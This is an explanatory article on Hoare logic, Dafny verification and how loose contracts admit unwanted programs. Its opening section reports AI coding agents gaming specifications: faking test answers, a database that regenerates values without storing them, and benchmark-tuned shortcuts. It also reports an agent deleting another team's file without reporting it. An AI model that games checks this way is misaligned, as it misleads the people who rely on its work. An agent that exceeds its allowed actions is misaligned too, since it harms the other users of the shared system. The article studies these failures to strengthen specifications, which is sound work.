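# Hoare logic and the specification bottleneck: whether formally verified AI-written software can still game its specification

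## Formal verification, AI-written code and specification gaming

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets its specification, a precise, machine-readable statement of what the program must guarantee. A verifier is a program that checks this for every input the specification permits. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare published the basic logic, a set of rules for reasoning about a program one statement at a time. For decades the method was practical for few projects because specialists took so long to write the proofs. Language models now write code quickly and increasingly write the proofs too. In *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) reports that Leo de Moura, who created the proof system Lean, thinks engineers may come to spend more of their effort stating what software should do and reviewing whether those statements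 capture what people want.

The review matters because a verifier checks a program only against its specification, which can omit or misstate what the person who asked for the program wanted. Human programmers usually fill such gaps with common sense. An AI system that tries hundreds of versions and keeps whichever scores best may fill them in a way no engineer would have considered.

### Intent, specification, implementation and proof

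*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) illustrates how a request can go wrong with the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." One person may want to keep a single copy of each number, so that the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. Another may want to remove every repeated number, which leaves 1, 3, 4. The *intent* is what the person wants, whether or not they put it into words, and the typed request is a partial record of it.

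A *specification* for the second reading could have two conditions. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must appear in the result. The *implementation* is the code that does the job. The *proof* is an argument, in a form a machine can check, that this code meets those conditions for every possible list. (The two conditions are Lahiri's own, and they are looser than they look. They also accept the answer 4, 3, 1, 1, so a verified function for removing duplicates could return some.)

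Only the person who makes the request has the intent, but the specification, implementation and proof can each come from people or software. An engineer may write the specification, or a model may translate it from ordinary language, which researchers call autoformalization. Sometimes an older program serves as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), an agent receives a reference function and must return a faster one with a machine-checked proof that the two are equivalent. A model typically writes the implementation. The proof may come from a model, a person or an automatic solver, and often from a mixture of these.

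The verifier checks the specification, the implementation and the proof against one another. Suppose a model takes the first reading of the request, writes a specification for it, and then writes code and a proof to match. The proof passes, but the person who wanted 1, 3, 4 gets a verified program that does the wrong thing. No further automatic check can establish by itself that the specification is correct because, as Lahiri argues, only the user can judge that.

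Four tools come up repeatedly in this field. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes requirements beside the code, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code meets them. Verus does the same for code in Rust, a language common in systems software. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a system in which people or models write proofs that a small trusted program, the kernel, checks. Rocq, called Coq until 2025, is an older proof assistant with the same basic design.

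### Tests and proofs

Most programmers check their code with tests: they run it on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, work out how much this can miss. If a program fails on a fraction ε of inputs, and a tester draws k inputs at random, the chance that every test passes is

(1 − ε)^k.

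If one input in 10,000 triggers a bug, 1,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. Ten times as many tests would still miss it more than a third of the time. Testers do better than random draws because they target the kinds of mistake they know about, but this helps only with mistakes somebody has thought of. Java's standard library contained a faulty binary search for nearly a decade. The code found the midpoint of a range by adding its two ends and halving the sum, but the sum overflowed for very large arrays, and no test used an array big enough to show this.

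A proof covers all the permitted inputs at once. Lorica describes lean-zip, a data compression library written in Lean, whose central theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back exactly the original. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the library to make it faster, and a change that broke the theorem could not go in until the proof worked again. In one published benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 for a Rust implementation, though other optimised libraries remained faster. This approach is appealing for AI-written code because agents can attempt aggressive changes and nobody has to read each one to know that the data will survive. But the theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that copied its input unchanged, so the project needs benchmarks alongside the proof.

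Proofs also fail differently from tests. A test suite can accept a wrong program, while a verifier rejects any program without a valid proof, even if the program is correct. Amrollahi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, 189 small programming tasks in Lean. It proved its own code correct on 29 of them. On another 113, the code passed every test, but the model found neither a proof nor a counterexample within fifty attempts at each. Newer models will probably leave fewer cases open, but tests and proofs will still fail in these different ways. When a verifier does accept a program, the program meets the stated specification, provided the trusted base is sound. That base is everything the proof relies on without proving it, such as the checker itself and its model of the programming language.

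### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means satisfying a stated objective in a way its author did not want. Researchers often call it reward hacking when the objective is a score that a model is trained or told to maximise. The definition depends only on the result, which is useful because a model's motives are hard to establish and different motives can produce results that look alike.

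In *SpecBench* (2026), a study of coding agents on long tasks, one agent was asked to build a C compiler. It wrote a program that recognised the visible test files and returned stored answers. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Another agent built a database with separate code for each feature of the query language. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, which combined the features. The study treats the first case as a deliberate exploit and the second as a design failure, and finds deliberate exploits rare.

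In a much-discussed case from 2026, a database stored no data. Lorica (2026) retells it in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, from a talk by the computer scientist Ion Stoica. The original account comes from Stoica's group at Berkeley. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a pipeline in which AI agents write a key-value store from scratch for one workload. A key-value store is a simple database in which a user saves a value under a key and later asks for it back.

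After about twelve rounds without progress, Jitskit reported a sixfold jump in throughput. A human reviewer was suspicious, read the code, and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that handles reads. The benchmark derived each test value from its key and a small seed. The agent's code kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on every read. The returned bytes matched what the benchmark had written, so the correctness checks passed even though the database had never stored the values.

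According to Liu and colleagues, the agent had violated a requirement that no one had written down. Lorica distinguishes two faults. The requirements did not state that the system must store whatever users supply, and the benchmark used predictable values, which real users might not. The researchers added hidden randomness to the test values and an auditing agent that periodically reads the code for such tricks and writes new tests against them. Without the auditor, gaming was common. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, working alone from the same written requirements, gamed several of the workloads, in one case by delaying index updates until an untimed validation phase.

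### How often current agents cheat

Some newer models show very little of this behaviour, but it has not disappeared. The security company Gray Swan measures it in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026. For 20 models, the tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, as reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

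Cheating here covers more than fooling a test. Faisal lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

How often models cheat depends heavily on circumstances, so the low figures may not hold in other settings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, with about 20,000 agents in all. When agents were told in their instructions that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*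 that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations.

### What a proof leaves open

These results mostly concern tests and other partial checks. In the case of the Berkeley database, requiring a proof would probably have prevented the problem. The paper's example requirements include the rule that a read returns the last value written, and a proof would have to cover every possible value. The agent's trick cannot meet that requirement, because a 16-byte seed can take 2^128 forms while a 100-byte value, the size in the example workload, can take 2^800, so most values would come back wrong. The case is therefore better evidence against testing than against proof. However, the same code could pass verification if someone had written the benchmark's predictable pattern into the specification as an assumption about the inputs.

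AI agents wrote a second database engine, Cornell's GenDB-V, and its makers formally verified it. They reported speeds 22 to 61 times those of the conventional engines Umbra and DuckDB. Thomas Neumann, who has a stake in the comparison as the researcher behind Umbra, examined the claim in Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026). He found that the largest gains came from data structures the agents had prepared in advance for individual benchmark queries. A plainer mode without these structures ran roughly three times faster than its rivals, but its code had the numbering scheme of the benchmark's data generator built in. For instance, customer k is at row k − 1, so the engine can calculate the row instead of searching for it.

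The code first checks that the scheme holds. According to *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026), a commentary on the case, its answers therefore stay correct on every database, but its speed depends on the benchmark's own data. The proof had no errors, but it covered only the correctness of the answers. The agents were also trying to make the code fast, and the shortcut appeared in that part of the goal.

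If the tests agree with the specification, every program that meets the specification also passes the tests, but usually far more programs pass the tests than meet the specification. The Berkeley program passed the tests but, on the reading above, did not meet the specification. Requiring a proof rules out such programs, but not those that meet the specification and are still unacceptable to the person who asked for them. GenDB-V's shortcut is one of these, at least on Neumann's view of what a fast database is for.

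A capable optimiser confined to S may still exploit the gap between specification and intent. Whether it does depends partly on the specification, since a tight one leaves few unwanted programs to find. It also depends on whether an unwanted program scores better or is easier to prove than the one the specification's author intended, and on whether training has taught the model to look for such programs.

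## How Hoare logic proves a program correct

A verifier applies a few rules to the program's text without running it. Alan Turing proposed the basic idea in 1949, as *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) recounts. A programmer would write down definite assertions about a routine, which a checker could confirm one at a time and which together would imply that the whole routine was right. *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) made this a formal method for flowcharts. Floyd attached a proposition to each arrow and gave conditions for each box that ensure that if the proposition on the way in is true, the proposition on the way out is true too.

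Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) applies the same treatment, which Hoare credits to Floyd, to ordinary program text. The paper is only a few pages long and covers a tiny language. Its central notation is now known as the Hoare triple:

{P} C {Q}

This means that if P is true before program C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. For instance, {x = 4} x := x + 1 {x = 5} is a true triple, where := gives the variable on the left a new value. (Hoare wrote P {Q} R, with Q for the program, so the letters in the original can mislead a modern reader.)

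### The rules

In the table, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". P[x := t] is the assertion P with x replaced by the expression t.

| Rule | What one must prove first | What follows | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | nothing | {P[x := t]} x := t {P} | Whatever should be true of x afterwards must be true of t beforehand. |
| Sequence | {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} | {P} C₁; C₂ {Q} | C₁ must end in a state from which C₂ can reach Q. |
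| Conditional | {P ∧ B} C₁ {Q} and {P ∧ ¬B} C₂ {Q} | {P} if B then C₁ else C₂ {Q} | Both branches must reach Q. |
| Consequence | P ⇒ P′, {P′} C {Q′} and Q′ ⇒ Q | {P} C {Q} | A proved triple stays true if one assumes more or promises less. |
| While | {P ∧ B} C {P} | {P} while B do C {P ∧ ¬B} | What every pass preserves still holds at the end, when the test is false. |

The assignment rule works backwards from the condition we want after an assignment. Suppose we want x > 5 after x := x + 1. The rule replaces x with x + 1 in that condition, so x + 1 > 5 must hold before the assignment. The proof therefore runs from the end of the program towards the beginning.

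The while rule lets a finite proof cover a loop that may run any number of times. Its assertion P is called the loop invariant. If P holds before the loop and each pass preserves it, P holds after any number of passes. Only the consequence rule brings in facts about numbers. Hoare's 1969 paper includes all of these rules except the conditional rule, which was added soon afterwards.

### Division by repeated subtraction

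Hoare's own example divides x by y by subtracting y again and again. All variables are nonnegative integers, q is meant to end up as the quotient, and r as the remainder:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := q + 1)
```

The invariant is x = r + y·q. In words, the part of x not yet divided up, plus y times the number of subtractions so far, always adds up to x. With x = 7 and y = 2 the program runs like this:

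| Point in the run | r | q | r + y·q | Is y ≤ r? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 7 | 0 | 7 + 0 = 7 | yes |
| After pass 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 + 2 = 7 | yes |
| After pass 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 | yes |
| After pass 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 + 6 = 7 | no, so the loop stops |

So 7 divided by 2 is 3, remainder 1. The trace tests only this input, whereas Hoare's twelve-line proof, given below in modern notation, covers every input.

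| Line | What is proved | By |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | true ⇒ x = x + y·0 | arithmetic |
| 2 | {x = x + y·0} r := x {x = r + y·0} | assignment |
| 3 | {x = r + y·0} q := 0 {x = r + y·q} | assignment |
| 4 | {true} r := x {x = r + y·0} | consequence (1, 2) |
| 5 | {true} r := x; q := 0 {x = r + y·q} | sequence (4, 3) |
| 6 | x = r + y·q ∧ y ≤ r ⇒ x = (r − y) + y·(q + 1) | arithmetic |
| 7 | {x = (r − y) + y·(q + 1)} r := r − y {x = r + y·(q + 1)} | assignment |
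| 8 | {x = r + y·(q + 1)} q := q + 1 {x = r + y·q} | assignment |
| 9 | {x = (r − y) + y·(q + 1)} r := r − y; q := q + 1 {x = r + y·q} | sequence (7, 8) |
| 10 | {x = r + y·q ∧ y ≤ r} r := r − y; q := q + 1 {x = r + y·q} | consequence (6, 9) |
| 11 | {x = r + y·q} while loop {x = r + y·q ∧ ¬(y ≤ r)} | while (10) |
| 12 | {true} whole program {x = r + y·q ∧ ¬(y ≤ r)} | sequence (5, 11) |

Lines 1 to 5 show that the invariant holds when the loop starts. The precondition is "true", which places no demand on the inputs. Lines 6 to 10 show that one pass preserves the invariant. The main step is line 6, which shows that subtracting y from r and adding one more y to the product leaves the total unchanged. This step needs the loop test y ≤ r because these are nonnegative integers, and subtracting y from r and then adding it back is only certain to give r again if y is no larger than r. Line 11 applies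 the while rule, and line 12 joins the initialization to the loop. The result is that x = r + y·q and the remainder r is smaller than the divisor y.

Each line either is a fact of arithmetic or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a machine can check the proof. But no rule produces the invariant x = r + y·q. Somebody has to think of it, and Apt and Olderog call finding it essential for the proof to succeed.

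Computers can represent only a finite range of integers. Hoare chose axioms that hold for both finite and infinite ranges of nonnegative integers. They hold whether a sum too large for the machine stops the program, sticks at the largest value or wraps round to zero, so the division proof is valid on all three kinds of machine. A proof that assumes unlimited integers can accept code that fails on a real computer. Such a proof would not have caught the fault in the Java library's binary search.

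Hoare called the final assertion a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for the program to be correct. For instance, it does not require the program to leave x and y unchanged, and it does not guarantee that the program will finish.

### Partial and total correctness

If the program runs with x = 7 and y = 0, each pass subtracts 0 from r, so r stays at 7 while q keeps increasing. The test 0 ≤ r therefore always holds, and the loop never ends.

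Line 12 nevertheless covers this input, since its precondition is "true". Its postcondition includes r < y, which here means r < 0, and no nonnegative integer is less than zero. The triple still holds because it describes only runs that finish, and no run with y = 0 does. We can even prove {y = 0} program {false} in the logic. The proof adds y = 0 to the invariant, and every pass preserves this longer invariant because the loop does not change y. On exit, r < y and y = 0 would give r < 0, which is impossible, so "false" follows.

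This kind of guarantee is called *partial correctness*. It means that every run that starts in a state satisfying P and finishes will end in a state satisfying Q. *Total correctness* adds that every run starting in a state satisfying P does finish. Hoare knew that his rules gave no basis for proving termination. Programs can also stop early for reasons outside their text, such as a limit on storage or time. He thought that, apart from ruling out infinite loops, it was probably better to prove partial correctness and rely on the machine to warn when it had to abandon a run.

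Floyd had already described how to prove that a loop ends, and Turing had suggested the same method in 1949. The prover finds a quantity that decreases at every step but cannot decrease forever. In Apt and Olderog's version, this quantity is an integer expression t, and the while rule also requires that the invariant imply t ≥ 0 and that each pass through the loop decrease t.

For division, t can be r. The precondition must now say that y > 0, and the invariant becomes

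r ≥ 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ x = r + y·q.

The invariant includes r ≥ 0, so r cannot fall below zero. Each pass through the loop replaces r with r − y, which is smaller because y is positive and still at least zero because the loop runs only when y ≤ r. On the inputs 7 and 2, r goes 7, 5, 3, 1. Without the assumption y > 0, the proof fails because it requires r − y < r, which is false when y is zero. Trying to prove termination therefore reveals the missing assumption, even if nobody thought to test that case.

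### Weakest preconditions

The proof above required someone to choose the assertion between each pair of statements. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, showed how to calculate most of them. For a program C and a desired postcondition Q, the weakest precondition wp(C, Q) is the condition satisfied by exactly those starting states from which C is certain to finish with Q true. "Weakest" means that it demands no more than necessary. To prove {P} C {Q} in the sense of total correctness, one then has to prove a single implication:

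P ⇒ wp(C, Q).

For code without loops the calculation is mechanical:

- wp(x := t, Q) is Q with t in place of x, as in Hoare's assignment rule.
- wp(C₁; C₂, Q) is wp(C₁, wp(C₂, Q)), so one works backwards from the last statement.
- For a conditional, each branch must guarantee Q whenever the test selects that branch.

Dijkstra used this to derive programs as well as to check them. Suppose m should become the larger of x and y. The postcondition is that m equals x or y and is at least as large as both. Substituting x for m simplifies this condition to x ≥ y, so the assignment m := x is correct when x ≥ y. Likewise, m := y is correct when y ≥ x, and the two cases together cover every input.

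Loops are harder. Dijkstra defined the weakest precondition of a loop through a series of conditions, one for each limit on the number of passes. It is possible to work these out by hand for the division loop, with x = r + y·q ∧ r < y as the postcondition. All of them include x = r + y·q, and the other part changes as follows:

- to finish without any pass, r < y;
- to finish within one pass, r < 2y;
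- to finish within k passes, r < (k + 1)·y.

The weakest precondition requires that a suitable k exists. A large enough k always exists when y is positive (for x = 7 and y = 2 it is 3, as in the trace), but none exists when y is zero. Working back through q := 0 and r := x turns the equation into x = x, which is always true. This leaves only y > 0, the condition that line 12 lacked.

This worked because the pattern was easy to spot. In general, the definition is an infinite list of alternatives, which no tool can write out. Dijkstra concluded that a loop requires "the invention" of an invariant and a decreasing quantity, while the rest is closer to routine.

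His definition also rules out triples such as {y = 0} program {false}, because no program can finish in an impossible state. He called this principle the Law of the Excluded Miracle. A program can therefore be proved totally correct with an impossible postcondition only if no input meets the precondition.

### From annotated code to proof obligations

Floyd wrote in 1967 that if programmers labelled only the entrances to a program and one point in each innermost loop, a verifying program could fill in the other assertions and try to prove them mechanically. Modern verifiers work in much this way. In *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*, Filliâtre has written up Floyd's own examples, including division, for a verifier called Why3.

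In Dafny, the division program could look like this:

```
method Divide(x: int, y: int) returns (q: int, r: int)
  requires x >= 0 && y > 0      // contract
  ensures x == r + y * q        // contract
  ensures 0 <= r < y            // contract
{
  r := x; q := 0;
  while y <= r
    invariant x == r + y * q    // helps the proof
    invariant 0 <= r            // helps the proof
    decreases r                 // helps the proof
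  { r := r - y; q := q + 1; }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` lines are the postcondition. Dafny translates such code into a simpler language called Boogie. As *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) describes it, Boogie computes the weakest precondition of the body and generates the implication P ⇒ wp(C, Q). At the loop it uses the invariant the programmer supplied, so there is no infinite list to deal with. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, set out the resulting obligations for a loop that sums the numbers from 1 to n. For division they come to this:

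- **On entry**, the invariant must hold: x ≥ 0 ∧ y > 0 ⇒ x = x + y·0 ∧ 0 ≤ x.
- **On each pass**, if the invariant and y ≤ r hold, then the invariant must hold again for the new values, so x = (r − y) + y·(q + 1) and 0 ≤ r − y. The decreasing quantity must also shrink, so r − y < r.
- **On exit**, the invariant together with r < y must imply the postcondition.

The proof can use y > 0 throughout, since the loop never assigns to y. The obligations now contain only arithmetic. An automatic solver, often Z3, searches for values that would make an obligation false. If it can show that there are none, the obligation holds, and when all the obligations hold, the program is verified. Without y > 0 in the contract, y could be 0, which would make r − y < r false, so Dafny would reject the method. A programmer who wants a loop that may run forever can write `decreases *`. According to the *Specifications*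 chapter of Dafny's manual, this skips the termination proof, but any method that contains or calls such code must be marked `decreases *` too.

The verifier also uses contracts to check function calls. At a call to `Divide`, it must prove that the arguments satisfy the `requires` clause, and afterwards it may assume the `ensures` clauses. The caller's proof uses nothing else about the code of `Divide`.

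In a small puzzle by John McCarthy, which Nezamabadi and colleagues use as an example, the proof that a recursive function terminates relies on the function's own contract. The function M(n) returns n − 10 if n is above 100, and otherwise returns M(M(n + 11)). Its contract is that the result is 91 for every n up to 100, and n − 10 above that. To show that the recursion ends, the verifier checks that 111 − n gets smaller at each call. It clearly does for the inner call, whose argument is n + 11. The outer call's argument is the inner call's result, so the verifier uses the contract to determine it. The result is 91 if n is at most 89, and n + 1 if n is between 90 and 100. Both are larger than n, so 111 − n shrinks again. The proof can use M's contract while proving it because each use concerns a call with a smaller value of 111 − n.

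When a model writes both kinds of annotation, mistakes in each kind have different effects. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (2024) describes the usual workflow, in which developers write code with preconditions and postconditions, then add loop invariants and assertions to help the verifier. A mistake in an invariant or assertion can only make the proof fail. The invariant 0 ≤ r alone holds after every pass, but it does not imply x = r + y·q at the end, so the exit obligation fails. The invariant q = 0 is true on entry but false after one pass. A model can therefore guess invariants any number of times, and nobody has to read the one that works. A mistake in `requires` or `ensures`, however, changes what the proof establishes.

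A few other items belong with the contract, though they can look like technical details. A `modifies` clause lists the arrays and objects that a method may change. The keyword `old` refers to a value before the method ran. For example, the contract of a method that swaps two array entries has to state that `a[i]` now equals the old `a[j]`. The definitions that a contract uses also matter. In Filliâtre's version of Floyd's summing program, the postcondition is that the result equals `sum a 1 (n+1)`, which means what a reader expects only if the library defines `sum` in the usual way. The `decreases` clause is mostly just a helper, since any measure that works is as good as another, but `decreases *` gives up the guarantee of termination.

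These lines don't affect what the program does when it runs. Nezamabadi and colleagues' compiler discards `ensures` and `invariant` clauses because they are needed only for the proof.

### Soundness and relative completeness

Rules for proving programs correct could themselves be wrong. They are *sound* if they prove only true triples. Apt and Olderog state that if all the implications used in the consequence steps are true, then every triple derived in Hoare's system is true in the sense of partial correctness. In the division proof, those implications are lines 1 and 6. With the stronger while rule, the same holds for total correctness.

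The soundness of the rules needs proof because plausible rules have turned out to be faulty. Cook (1978), in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, reports that published rules for procedure calls usually had technical bugs, and that earlier versions of the paper had them too. Cook found some of these bugs only by trying to prove the rules sound.

The same concern applies to tools, since researchers have found soundness bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler. Nezamabadi and colleagues responded by writing a new generator of proof obligations for part of the Dafny language and proving it sound in the proof assistant HOL4. Their theorem covers total correctness. If each method's precondition implies the weakest precondition of its body, then every method meets its specification when started in a state that satisfies its precondition. Their generator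 does not yet connect to an automatic solver, so they proved the obligations for McCarthy's function and the array swap by hand and did not attempt the proofs for their other examples.

*Completeness* is the reverse property, that the rules can prove every true triple. Neither these rules nor any other mechanical system can do this without qualification. The triple {true} C {false} is true exactly when C never halts on any input, so a system that proved all true triples could list every program that never halts. No algorithm can produce this list if the language includes ordinary arithmetic.

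Cook showed that the rules can prove every triple that is true in the sense of partial correctness, given two assumptions. The first is that a proof may use any true statement about the data, such as a fact of arithmetic, without proving it. The second is that the language of assertions is expressive, meaning that for every precondition and program it can describe the set of states in which the program may finish. This result is called *relative completeness* because it depends on a supply of true statements from outside the rules. Cook writes that how one establishes the implications in a consequence step is "not the concern of this axiom system".

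Both assumptions can fail. An assertion language with addition but no multiplication, for example, is not expressive, because programs can multiply by adding repeatedly and so reach sets of states that no formula in the language describes. In practice, the assumption that fails is that every true statement is available to the proof, because Z3 cannot always prove a true obligation.

Relative completeness also gives only limited help with loops. It guarantees that an invariant exists, and one version of the proof defines it as the condition satisfied by all states from which the loop, if it ends, ends with the postcondition true. For division, this condition is y = 0 or x = r + y·q, which is usable. Apt and Olderog note that for larger programs, writing the condition in the language of arithmetic gives unnatural formulas. People, and now models, therefore still look for simpler invariants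 themselves.

Soundness and completeness both concern what follows once P and Q are fixed, and anyone may write P and Q. Hoare wrote in 1969 that the most important property of a program is "whether it accomplishes the intentions of ...". His techniques apply if someone can describe those intentions rigorously, as assertions about the values of variables, but he gave no rule for checking that the description is right.

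## How a proved program can miss its purpose

Hoare's rules take P and Q as given, and most pairs of P and Q fit a great many programs. *Notes on Program Semantics and Derivation* treats a triple as an equation in which the program is the unknown. If the postcondition is only x = y, the solutions include x := y, y := x, and setting both variables to 17. Gordon (2016), in *Background reading on Hoare Logic*, identifies a specification with the set of all its solutions:

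[P, Q] = { C | ⊢ [P] C [Q] }

Here ⊢ means "one can prove", and the square brackets on the right stand for total correctness. Gordon uses the idea to derive programs. Each design decision narrows the set until one program remains.

Call this set S. Weakening the specification, by assuming more about the inputs or promising less about the result, can add programs to S but never remove any, because the consequence rule turns any proof of the original specification into a proof of the weaker one. The weakest specification is the triple {false} C {true}, which every program satisfies. Keller (2013), in *(Imperative) Program Logic*, calls this minimal stringency.

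*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) represents the user's intent as a set U, which contains every program the user would accept. There are usually several. For example, a user who wants to clone a Git repository will not mind if the program reinstalls Git first. The paper defines a program as correct exactly when it belongs to U, but no tool can test whether it does. A verifier instead tests whether the program belongs to S, the set of programs that satisfy the specification. Councilman and colleagues expect S to contain all of U and some other programs. For instance, a request to create a file at a certain path leaves out the file's contents, owner and permissions, and the user probably has preferences about those.

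Programs that meet the specification but not its purpose make gaming possible, though a programmer with ordinary habits may never write one. Gaming becomes likely when such programs are faster, shorter or easier to prove correct than those that serve the purpose.

In a ladder problem from a public benchmark, a wrong program is shorter, faster and easier to prove than the correct one. The method `AddMinimumRungs` takes the heights of a ladder's rungs and computes how many more the ladder needs so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero. The benchmark's own code computes the number correctly, using a loop with five invariants. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) replaced all of that code with `result := 0`, which needs no invariants, and Dafny verified that too. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum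 step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

Trivial programs like this satisfy many loose contracts. Silva and colleagues examined 431 contracts that allow more than one output for some input. For 69% of them, replacing the whole body with default values produced a verified program that gave a different answer. The benchmark's makers had asked a model to write many of these contracts loosely, so the figure does not measure how loose contracts are in practice. But it suggests that the unwanted programs in a loose S are often very simple.

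Still, the original ladder code did what it was meant to do, although its contract did not require it to. The same was true of IronFleet, a distributed system written and verified in Dafny. Its specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once, but the code ensured it anyway. Silva and colleagues report that other researchers later removed this protection with a small patch, and the system still verified. The gap had done no harm because IronFleet's developers wanted the right behaviour and had no reason to drop it.

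### Hardening the division contract

Hoare proved that the division program ends with x = r + y·q and r < y. If we keep this postcondition and forget the program, the following also meets it:

x := 0; r := 0; q := 0; y := 1

Applying the assignment rule backwards leaves only 0 = 0 + 1·0 and 0 < 1 to prove. The program replaces both inputs with numbers that make the answer trivial. It also finishes on every input, whereas Hoare's program runs forever when y is zero. Requiring total correctness, without changing anything else, would therefore reject Hoare's program and accept this one.

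Pichon-Pharabod (2020), in *Hoare Logic and Model Checking*, uses the same trick on a contract for the larger of two numbers, which a program can meet by setting every variable to zero. The remedy is to give the original values names that the program cannot touch. With X and Y for the starting values of x and y, the division contract becomes

{x = X ∧ y = Y} C {X = r + Y·q ∧ r < Y}.

(Dafny makes this unnecessary for plain numbers, because a method cannot assign to its own inputs.)

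Hoare's variables were nonnegative. With ordinary integers, which can be negative, the new contract has another gap. For X = 7 and Y = 2, the answer q = 100, r = −193 passes, because −193 + 200 = 7 and −193 is less than 2. Every other q from 3 upwards also passes with a suitable r. A program can exploit this for any nonnegative X and positive Y:

q := x; r := x − y·x

Given 7 and 2, the program returns q = 7 and r = −7. It has no loop, so it is faster than repeated subtraction and easier to prove.

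Adding 0 ≤ r removes these answers. A program that loops forever still passes under partial correctness, so the contract must also require termination. The contract must then assume Y > 0, because no r satisfies 0 ≤ r < Y when Y is zero or negative, so no terminating program could meet the contract for those inputs.

Now only one answer is possible. Suppose q, r and q′, r′ both meet the contract. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

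r − r′ = Y·(q′ − q).

Both remainders lie between 0 and Y − 1, so they differ by less than Y. Their difference is also a multiple of Y, so it must be zero. Therefore r = r′ and q = q′. Dividing 7 by 2 must give 3 remainder 1, and an optimiser that must supply a proof can't return anything else.

Silva and colleagues call a specification *strong* if at least one input meets the precondition and every such input has exactly one permitted output. A specification is *weak* if some permitted input has several permitted outputs, *vacuous* if no input meets the precondition, and *infeasible* if some permitted input has no permitted output. To show that a specification is strong, they have Dafny prove from the specification alone that two calls on the same input return the same result. The argument about q and q′ proves this for division.

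A proof can succeed even when the contract is flawed. Gordon's notes derive the division program from a postcondition that requires R ≤ Y, where R is the remainder and Y is the divisor, though Gordon evidently means R < Y. Every step is valid, since R < Y implies R ≤ Y, and the resulting program divides correctly. But the contract would also accept 2 remainder 2 as the answer to 6 divided by 2.

### Sorting and the empty list

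The obvious requirement for a sorting program is that its output be in increasing order. An empty list meets that requirement, as *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points out, because nothing in it is out of order. The table shows what happens with the input [3, 1, 3] as the contract gets tighter. The right answer, [1, 3, 3], satisfies every version.

| Conditions on the output | A wrong output that passes |
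|---|---|
| In order | [ ] |
| In order, same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order, same length, same set of values | [1, 1, 3] |
| In order, same values with the same number of copies of each | none |

The last row compares *multisets*, collections in which the number of copies counts. Keller's slides go straight from the second row to the last, showing a loop that sets every array element to 0 and then adding the multiset condition. A person writing a specification can easily stop at the first row. *The Specification Spectrum*, a 2026 essay about reducing guesswork in AI coding, gives a sample property for testing a sorting function. The property checks only the order, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

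An optimiser rewarded for speed also gains less from the wrong outputs further down the table. Returning an empty list takes no work. To return [1, 1, 3], a program must still find the distinct values and put them in order, which is often most of the work of sorting. A bug that copies the wrong element could still produce [1, 1, 3] by accident.

With the multiset condition, the contract allows only one output for a list of numbers, but it can allow several for a list of records. If a program sorts employees by department, two people in the same department may come out in either order. Many programmers expect a stable sort, which keeps such ties in their original order, so the contract needs a separate condition for stability.

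GenProg repairs faulty programs by a kind of evolution, in which variants that pass more tests have more offspring. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution (2018)* reports that MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a buggy sorting program, years before language models wrote much code. The tests measured whether the output was in order, and GenProg's repaired program always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. A verifier with the same condition as its postcondition would also have accepted this repair.

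### Kinds of gap

These contracts have different kinds of gaps, which need different kinds of repairs. Each division program below satisfies a contract with one of these gaps.

| Gap | A program that passes | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weak postcondition | q := x; r := x − y·x | Add 0 ≤ r |
| Over-strong precondition | If the contract assumes y = 1: q := x; r := 0 | Assume only what callers can guarantee |
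| Non-termination | A loop that never ends | Require a quantity that decreases |
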